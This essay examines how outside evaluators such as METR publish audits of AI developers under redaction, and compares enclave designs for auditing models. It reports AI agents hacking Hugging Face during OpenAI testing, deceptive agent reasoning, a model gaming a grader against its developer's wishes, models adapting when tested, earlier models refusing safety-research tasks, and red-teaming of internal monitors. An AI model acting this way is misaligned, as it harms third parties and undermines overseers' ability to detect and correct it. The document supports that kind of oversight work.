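METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the facts it gave METR only in private messages. Some of these facts changed METR's assessment, whereas the five redacted passages had little influence on it. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse tasks related to AI safety research. METR objected that Anthropic needed to analyse the cause. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, but readers don't know what the explanation was.

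In another case, METR published enough for readers to follow its reasoning. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that staff had done a basic review of those by hand. METR reported both facts when it explained why it had downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

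A report can also rest on confidential evidence without containing any redactions. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the automation of AI research. The report had no specific redactions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the five redacted passages from the Opus 4.6 report among the evidence METR considered. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much of the evidence readers can see.

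Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if this had happened. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of its predecessor. METR said the missing information was not needed for any major conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR said it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future.

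Anthropic revised its own report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from the updated review. It published both versions, with a list of the dropped objections, and METR (2026) recommends the earlier one because it covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later version, readers would not have known how many problems an outsider had found in Anthropic's original report.

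### A report that no company could veto

METR tried different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

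METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report using those facts. No company had the right to approve the public report. Each received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

The companies could therefore withhold facts but not veto METR's conclusions. Researchers who use England's linked school and justice records have similar protection. An enclave could adopt the same rule, although a conclusion is less persuasive if the company has withheld most of the facts behind it.

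METR acknowledges the weaknesses of this arrangement. Until a company had approved the non-public facts about itself, it could leave silently for any reason. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a damaging private report, the public report could have looked the same. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, METR could say from the start that the work was happening.

Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It removed a number of interesting supporting details without showing readers where. Anonymity offers limited protection in a group of four, because each company knows which facts are its own and that the rest must be about one of the other three.

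METR's dependence on the companies' goodwill affected its decisions too. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. OpenSAFELY's ban on identifying GP practices similarly limits comparisons between practices.

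### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members to investigate, with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in detail.

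OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and returned for two days in early August. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for another two days and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

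The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, with raw chains of thought. OpenAI said it had not redacted them, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages the agents had written and searched the transcripts for the action behind each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. Investigators working in an enclave could use the same kind of test, because they cannot rely on a company's selection of evidence unless they can find what it left out.

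The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment for the work, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI kept more control over the scope. It limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report, which the investigators neither saw in advance nor verified.

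According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff. They could run only one of the two models known to be involved. OpenAI appears to have withdrawn the other, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, from research use. Training incidents were also out of scope, and these limits left the investigators better able to describe the agents' behaviour than to explain its cause.

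### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, the whole set would contain nearly two billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish. The investigators had six days on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

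These agents searched the transcripts, picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators call the agents "often-unreliable" and say their work was difficult to check because both the transcripts and the analysis were hard to understand without a lot of context.

METR gives several examples of mistakes by analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated how concerning the act was.

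GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

An auditing agent's findings could contain all these mistakes and still pass a disclosure check, because a chart that omits half the data, for example, reveals no more secrets than a correct one. TREs can leave accuracy to researchers partly because a person who understands the analysis takes responsibility for it. METR's staff took responsibility for this report, but they admit they often had to defer to the agents.

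### From over 100 excerpts to thirty

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from the report.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed at most thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose original meaning they weren't sure of.

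This marking is better than silent rewording because readers can tell which words are the model's own. But a paraphrase can still leave out important details. Suppose an agent wrote, "This isn't allowed, but nobody will check," and an investigator paraphrased it as {The agent recognises that the action is not allowed.} The paraphrase is accurate, but it omits the agent's belief that it would not be caught, which could be the most important evidence in an investigation of deception.

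OpenAI's maximum of thirty also differs from an ordinary disclosure rule because it limits the total amount quoted, whereas a checker applying a threshold looks at what each table reveals. A limit on quantity makes some sense if the company fears that competitors could learn from its models' reasoning in bulk. But one excerpt could reveal an important secret even if a hundred others revealed none, so someone still needs to read each excerpt.

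The investigators marked some smaller redactions in the text. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used its internal model, some figures about the transcripts and part of an agent's name. The investigators also left out some search terms because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident.

OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes may have improved the report, but readers cannot see what they were. Output checkers in TREs try to avoid influencing reports in this way.

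### What a redaction summary statement can assure

METR puts a redaction summary statement at the start of a report, saying whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. According to the statement in the August report, OpenAI redacted no additional important information, "except where explicitly noted". The report on four companies has a similar statement.

METR explains that the August statement covers only important redactions that it and OpenAI could not agree how to describe in the text. OpenAI could therefore have removed something important and, as long as the report described the gap, METR would not have had to change the statement. Readers who want to know what is missing have to look for those descriptions in the report as well as read the statement.

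The statement gives readers some assurance, because people outside the company have seen the unredacted evidence and believe that the omissions do not undermine their conclusions. It may also discourage a company from removing the most important evidence, since METR would then have to say so at the top of the report.

However, METR judges importance by its own conclusions, and readers may have other questions. Suppose an investigator concludes that a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, and the company removes the detail that this happened in 30% of tests. The conclusion is still true, so the investigator could say that the company removed nothing important to it. But a hospital deciding whether to use the model would need to know whether the rate was 30% or 0.3%.

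The statement also covers only what a company removed from the report, not evidence the company never supplied, questions it placed out of scope or changes of emphasis the investigators accepted. It also does not give the number of redactions. In the report on four companies, METR removed several supporting details but did not think they mattered enough to warrant changing the statement.

### When most of the evidence is missing

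In November 2026, METR included a much less reassuring statement in a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

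METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR results for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's account of the process in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small number of relevant items entirely. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages for redaction. Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, and METR replaced it with a summary.

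The main conclusion remained. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see one supporting result, a rate of 1.9 times based on benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but not most of the evidence that METR found more informative, so they cannot judge whether that evidence justifies the conclusion.

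Besides a general warning, METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and other notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. These are more informative than a warning alone because they show readers which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. But METR also said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

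Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that releasing them would give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

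This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method. Readers can't easily tell how much of the missing evidence it applies to, because Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR told readers whether it accepted the label on each type of redaction. Similar judgements would be even more useful when a company removes most of the best evidence.

A company can also give readers a misleading impression without hiding its main result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible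 that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A checker looking only for confidential facts would have had no reason to object to the public wording.

According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's work on Anthropic's research speed is separate from its investigation of hacking incidents involving AI agents. METR's *Updates* list, which has entries up to 5 November 2026, includes no report on incidents at Anthropic. The list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so METR may have published a report on incidents at Anthropic elsewhere.

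### Criticism of the terms and METR's defence

A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted OpenAI to offer full editorial independence and the level of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Otherwise, the reader suggested, the law should force companies to accept investigations of serious incidents.

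In its defence, METR says it depends on good relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns affected decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. It also points out that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a busy period and supplied more data when asked.

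I find this a convincing explanation of why METR accepted the terms, since an organisation with no legal power to enter a company may have to choose between a restricted investigation and none. But it doesn't answer the reader's main complaint, because the public still cannot tell how much the report changed to protect the relationship. A reader of the report on four companies similarly commented that METR needs its relationships with companies more than the companies need its evaluations.

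NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Companies can probably put more pressure on METR through access than through money, since a company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some findings private. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later that year a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Publishing the full details before the companies had fixed these vulnerabilities could help an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, avoid detection.

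Secrets shared with an outside investigator could also be stolen from it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information, but the incidents give companies a reason to prefer that investigators work on site and take little away.

Someone could check the missing evidence without it being published. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions in the November report but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed it. He suggests that Congress ask for the full version and subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then compare the two versions and judge whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted information to Anthropic's competitors.

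## AI auditing agents and model enclaves

METR's investigators at OpenAI had AI agents read transcripts, but people decided what to look for. Anthropic has built auditing agents that decide this themselves. Separately, three projects have designed enclaves for examining a developer's model or data. No published account of those projects describes an auditing agent exporting findings from an enclave, so anyone planning such a system has to combine evidence from the work on auditing agents and the work on enclaves.

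### Finding flaws that researchers planted

In 2025 Anthropic described three agents that help it audit models such as Claude 4. To measure how well they worked, researchers trained models to have particular flaws and counted how often the agents found them:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a model's hidden goal by chatting with it, analysing data and examining its internals | Succeeded in 13% of single investigations and 42% of pooled ones |
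| Evaluation agent | Write and run a test for a behaviour that researchers specify | Told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Look for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator's task was one that Anthropic had earlier set for teams of human researchers. A single agent often fixated on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings. The improvement is large, but independent agents should have done better still. If each has a 13% chance of finding the goal, the chance that at least one of four finds it is already

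1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%.

A pooled rate of 42% with more than four agents suggests that the agents shared some mistakes or that pooling sometimes discarded a correct answer.

Tools that let the agent examine the model's internals and search the training data by meaning were key to finding the hidden goal. A developer may be reluctant to offer either kind to an outsider, since both expose far more than a chat window does. A model enclave that allowed only chat would be easier to secure but would deprive the agent of the tools that helped it most.

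The red-teaming result is less precise than the other two. The agent found seven of only ten planted behaviours, which is consistent with a success rate from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produced many transcripts that might be concerning, and a person had to review them. With an enclave, that person would have to either work inside it or receive many unreviewed conversations from it.

Anthropic points out that it developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal task it used for the test, which may have inflated the results. Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise naturally, and the agents sometimes lost track of long investigations. However, the red-teaming agent noticed several behaviours that nobody had planted and that Anthropic later reported in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations tended to drift into.

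In 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, and an agent that researchers can equip with different tools. The aim is to learn which tools are worth using, a question that Anthropic considers wide open. The answer would help developers decide which tools to allow in an enclave, because they could leave out risky ones that added little.

### What a finding contains

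In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator examined a model's internals and suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then tested the idea and confirmed it. A finding like this can combine several kinds of evidence, and each can mislead in its own way. The details below are invented:

| Part of the finding | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model promotes bottled water | It promotes anything sold in a bottle, but the agent stopped at its first idea |
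| Count | It recommended bottled water in 31 of 50 replies | Most of the questions were about places with unsafe tap water |
| Transcript excerpt | It told someone at home to buy a case of bottles | The agent chose the strangest of the 50 replies |
| Internal measurement | A pattern linked to bottled water was active before the reply | The same pattern responds to any mention of plastic |

A reviewer would need material the agent left out, such as the 50 questions and the other 49 replies, to discover these mistakes. Checking a finding can therefore require much more evidence than the agent quotes in it.

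A finding can also be true of one version of a model but not another. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version did what the grader would reward, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An export request would therefore have to identify the version tested, even if the developer considers the model's training history confidential.

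### Testing Gemini with secret questions

In August 2026 Google announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model with questions Google could not see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares hiding the questions from Google to keeping an exam paper from a student.

One evaluator, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

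The enclave's hardware encrypts everything in memory and signs a fingerprint of the software, so each party can check what is running before it sends anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties with secrets can share an enclave. Each uploads its code and confidential material, and the code runs only after both have approved it. They also agree in advance who will receive the result. If a party wants to hide part of its code, software checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

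In the general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate scores. In the pilot, AVERI received and decrypted the model's actual responses, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research, which summarises AVERI's own account, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative and small-scale quantitative results. In AVERI's test, the material went to these parties:

| Material | AVERI | Google | Public |
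|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes | No |
| Test prompts | Yes | No | No |
| The model's responses | Yes | No | No |
| AVERI's assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google therefore approved the code before the test but could not inspect the responses before AVERI received them. A TRE's checkers instead review each output after the analysis. Google probably risked little by giving up output review, because Flash-Lite is publicly available and anyone can collect its responses. The responses or raw reasoning of an unreleased model would be more sensitive.

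Keeping the prompts secret still depended partly on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues had intended to run the model using only open-source components, but replacing Google's proprietary code proved too much work. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. These gaps make the guarantee weaker than designed, though they don't mean that Google saw any prompts.

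The party that launches the enclave gets one extra power, the ability to switch it off. This would matter more in an adversarial audit. A developer hosting the enclave could not read the evaluator's prompts, but it could end an investigation that was going badly for the developer.

The 2026 pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* recounts that the earlier trial used an old public model and public test questions. OpenMined wrote the software for both. The pilot showed the public that two organisations could protect real secrets in this way, but nobody published a safety score for Gemini. An enclave can keep a developer from seeing the test questions, but it does not by itself give the evaluator a right to publish the results.

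### Measuring a model's internals

AVERI judged Gemini by its outputs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that such tests are becoming less reliable for behaviour like deception, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adapt. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave that also lets an auditor examine a model's internals. Alejandro Tlaie, who leads that work, and his Pour Demain colleague Farrell had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that auditors need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

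McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design on behalf of Tinfoil, the company that supplies the enclaves. It allows an auditor four operations:

| Operation | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| Activation capture | Which numbers the model computes as it processes a text |
| Representation steering | How the model's behaviour changes when the auditor alters those numbers |
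| Expert-routing analysis | Which specialised parts of the model handle each piece of text |
| Input gradients | Which parts of the input most affect the answer |

The auditor never receives the weights. Access controls limit what the auditor can examine, and export controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe these controls only in general terms. A similar proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, calls for a standard interface that supplies measurements without revealing the weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" that limits how much an auditor could extract. According to its abstract, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface for measuring internals still needs to be built and tested.

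Limiting each export separately would not be enough. Suppose that part of a tiny model multiplies two inputs by secret weights, *a* and *b*, and adds the results. An auditor exports a measurement showing that inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, and later another showing that inputs of 1 and 1 give 5:

2*a* + *b* = 7

*a* + *b* = 5

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a* = 2, so *b* must be 3. Finding both weights takes both measurements. This is the same problem as differencing between tables. A real layer may have thousands of inputs, but an auditor who could export exact inputs and outputs for enough different texts could calculate the weights of its simplest operations in the same way.

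The shape of the data can also be revealing. If an activation capture contains 5,000 numbers for every word fragment, a reader learns the width of that layer, which is part of the architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may regard even the size of the weights file as highly sensitive. It would be safer to export a summary, such as a statement that a pattern linked to deception was active in 41 of 50 conversations. But an outsider could not then test whether the pattern indicates deception.

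Apollo has proposed a different kind of limit for auditors who need a model's raw reasoning in bulk. MINT Research reports that Apollo would keep the work on the developer's machines and restrict how fast data could leave. Apollo thinks a competitor would need a large collection of reasoning to learn much. A speed limit suits the risk of large leaks, but it would not protect a secret that fits in one sentence, and neither would OpenAI's maximum of thirty excerpts.

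Pour Demain has tested how much an enclave slows these measurements. With GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, the enclave added 33% to the running time when the measuring tools were attached, compared with about 7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra delay came from a mode of operation that the tools require, which is slow even without an enclave. In the detailed timings, which appear to come from another model, a task inside the enclave took 0.49 seconds in ordinary use and 2.17 seconds with the tools. These tests suggest that the method is practical, though slow. They don't measure whether the export controls would stop a leak.

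### One bit from a signed plan

The Auditor in a box project has the strictest control on exports. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an open language model that runs in an enclave and checks private data under a plan signed by both parties. The plan specifies the inputs, each piece of code, each question for the model and the outputs. Neither party can change the plan alone, and both can study their own copies of the model beforehand.

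The final step can be a fixed program that releases only one bit, such as yes or no, regardless of what the model has written. An auditor might use it to check every week whether a developer was training its models on their chains of thought. The developer would know that the answer could not contain its training records.

Limiting each run to one bit is a strong protection only if the number of runs is also limited. An auditor who could choose a new yes-or-no question each time could find a secret number between one and a million in 20 runs by halving the range with each answer, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The signed plan makes this difficult because the developer has to agree to every question. Even with the plan, a dishonest model could output "yes" to signal something other than the answer to the agreed question.

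Plans can also release more than one bit of information. In an example about monitoring a customer's chats, an AI lab submits a question, and the model checks that the question complies with a published monitoring policy. If it does, the model applies the question to the chats. A fixed program then scans the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size, which is much like a TRE's threshold rule. The lab sees the result only if it passes a final policy check.

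If the model wrongly reports a violation, the accused party can appeal by supplying more context or proposing another question that would settle the matter. The model considers the appeal inside the enclave, under prompts that both parties have signed. The scheme's developers argue that this makes it safe to choose a sensitive test that raises more false alarms, because the accused party has the evidence and the motive to correct them.

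The argument doesn't work for missed violations. A developer that receives an undeserved clean result has no reason to appeal, and the auditor sees only the word "no". A guilty developer could also keep appealing until the model made a mistake. If each reworded appeal had a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, 20 attempts would give the developer a 64% chance of at least one success. To discourage this, the scheme records every appeal and rejection in a public log that nobody can edit.

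That log is also an output. When an appeal succeeds, the model adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 50 bits, so a plan to release only one bit would need to apply that limit to the log as well. Choosing the summary from a fixed list of permitted reasons would be safer.

A party could also hide instructions to the model in the data it supplies. Because the model is open, that party could test them on its own copy until they worked. The scheme relies on detecting such attempts and on penalties outside the enclave, such as a lawsuit. So far the scheme is a prototype that runs example plans in a real enclave.

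### Approving an investigation in advance

The bottled-water example shows what each design would allow if nobody had suspected the problem beforehand:

| Design | Could an auditor discover the habit? | What could the auditor take away? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini pilot | Only if the prompts happened to bring it out | All the model's responses |
| Pour Demain | Possibly, by exploring the model's internals | Measurements that the export controls permit |
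| Auditor in a box | Only if both parties had signed a plan to look for it | As little as a yes or no |

Approving each of an auditing agent's tests in advance would take a lot of time. Trask and colleagues found that the main burden of their method was the human work of agreeing legal terms and reviewing code. If an agent ran 200 tests and each side took 15 minutes to approve each one, each side would spend 50 hours on approvals. The developer would also see every test before it ran, so the questions would no longer be secret.

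The parties could instead approve the agent once and let it choose its own tests. They would then know which program was running but could not predict what it would write. A list of approved functions could stop the agent from opening a network connection, but not from putting a training secret in its report, because the report is supposed to leave the enclave. Someone would have to check the report before it was released, as TREs do with research outputs.

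The auditing agent may also contain secrets. If one company's model audited another's, the enclave would have to protect both sets of weights, but the pilot on Gemini ran on a single graphics processor. If the agent were an open model, its weights would not need protecting, and both sides could inspect it. But an open model may be a weaker investigator, and Anthropic's agents missed planted flaws even with access to model internals and training data.

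Auditor in a box presents its method as a supplement to open-ended investigation. It suggests that an independent evaluator first get broad access to a company, identify the important questions, and turn one of them into a plan that can run every week. The evaluator would return periodically to check that the plan still covered the company's real systems and to look for new questions. An auditing agent could do some of this exploration inside an enclave. If it found the bottled-water habit, it could propose a simple test for it, and the two parties could sign a plan to repeat that test on every new version of the model.

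## Which disclosure rules fit findings about a model

Statisticians use disclosure control so that readers can learn about a group without learning about any one person or firm in it. For example, a health researcher can report that 214 patients in a region have a diagnosis, and readers don't need to know who they are. But an audit finding is supposed to tell readers about one named model and, usually, its developer, because a hospital choosing a chatbot gains little from reading that an unnamed model gives dangerous advice.

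A checker who treated the model as the thing to hide would have to refuse almost every finding, because a single model is a group of one and falls below any minimum group size. No published guidance on output checking appears to address this problem. The argument for applying each rule to audits therefore rests on inference from what the rule protects, not on established practice.

### Whose secret is it?

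The handbook by Griffiths and colleagues tells checkers to establish the unit of observation, meaning the person or organisation whose confidentiality is at stake. It warns that the unit may not be the one it first seems to be. For example, an analyst might publish figures by site, each covering plenty of people, but if the sites are branches of one supermarket chain, the figures also describe the chain.

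An audit finding can involve several units at once. Suppose an agent studies a developer's logs and reports that the developer's model gave 312 users, three of them in Orkney, the wrong dose of a medicine. The three users need protection. The developer can reasonably ask the auditor not to reveal how it built the model, but it has no similar claim to hide the model's mistakes. A checker would have to consider the users, the developer's designs and the failure separately.

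Griffiths and colleagues accept that, in rare cases, publishing a finding may be worth the risk of identifying someone. For example, if one person in a clinical trial has a severe reaction, publishing that fact could lead doctors to stop using the drug. A TRE would treat such a release as an exception, whereas audits routinely single out the model they examine.

### Existing advice on what to withhold

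The closest thing to a list of protected items comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 the network still considered what evaluators should share an open question, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Canada's institute then proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the country's industry department (ISED) published.

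ISED advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default. They should at least publish the purpose of a test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It also identifies material that they should consider withholding:

| Material | Reason to withhold it | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test data with dangerous content | It may explain how to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack | How the evaluators built and validated the data, perhaps with synthetic examples |
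| Ways around a model's safeguards | Attackers could copy them | A general description from which readers cannot infer the technique |
| Test questions | Later models may train on them | A small share of the questions |

Evaluators can compare a model's scores on the published and unpublished questions. A much higher score on the published ones would suggest that the model had trained on them.

The list omits weights, architecture and user data, perhaps because many outside evaluators can only chat with a model and so can't leak any of these. An agent inside an enclave might have access to all three. The network's first formal guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), doesn't fill the gap. It recommends keeping questions or answers private but excludes adversarial testing, which is much of what an auditing agent would do.

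ISED also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. The table below applies them to the protected items in an enclave. The last three rows follow ISED's advice, and the first three extend it:

| Protected item | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withhold | Withhold | Already has them |
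| Architecture | Withhold | Share if needed to judge the finding | Already knows it |
| User data | Share only for large enough groups | Share if necessary and lawful | Already holds it |
| Hazardous instructions | Withhold | Share after vetting | Share if needed to fix the problem |
| Ways around safeguards | Withhold | Share securely | Share securely |
| Secret test questions | Withhold most | May hold them | Withhold most |

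The audiences for audit findings can't be ranked by trust, because each may see material that another may not. The developer has the weights but should not see most of the test questions, while a government institute might hold the questions but never the weights. An export request would therefore have to name its recipient. The SRS has a single level of clearance, but a model enclave would probably need a separate clearance for each audience.

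### When the result decides what stays secret

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has a similar scheme for tests of biological risk. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into public, trusted-network and private tiers, and the tier can depend on the result. For example, evaluators should normally name the model they tested, unless it is unreleased and the results could significantly increase the danger.

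This exception could itself reveal a bad result. If an evaluator names every model that passes, readers can infer from a report on an unnamed model that the evaluator found a serious problem, and they may be able to guess whose model it is. The evaluator could avoid this by deciding before the tests which details to publish. A policy of never naming unreleased models would work, for example, but it would also hide which of them passed.

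The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. TREs have less reason to let their protections expire, and Griffiths and colleagues advise checkers to protect the dead as well as the living. When an enclave's staff refuse to release a finding because of a temporary security risk, they could set a date to review the refusal.

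The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to examine that claim, and the evidence for it probably contains less that could help an attacker. By the same reasoning, a checker might allow more supporting evidence to be released with a clean audit result than with a finding of a dangerous ability.

### Thresholds and rounding

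A threshold suits any count of users or of other people mentioned in the evidence. In the example of the wrong doses, the checker should hide the count of three users in Orkney or merge Orkney with a larger area. The threshold has to apply to the number of people rather than conversations, because a single user could have had 40 conversations.

Minimum-count thresholds are poorly suited to counts of the model's own behaviour. If the agent writes 50 test prompts and the model fails nine of them, that count reveals nothing about any person, but a threshold of ten would remove it, along with every other failure rate from 2% to 18%. ACRO's default rule against zeros would cause a similar problem, since the most important result of an audit might be that a model refused none of 50 requests for help with a cyberattack.

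A threshold also fails to protect trade secrets, because the size of a number has no bearing on whether it is secret. For example, a large language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and a developer may want to keep the number of layers secret. If there are 80, the number is well above a threshold of ten, and rounding it to the nearest 5 leaves it unchanged.

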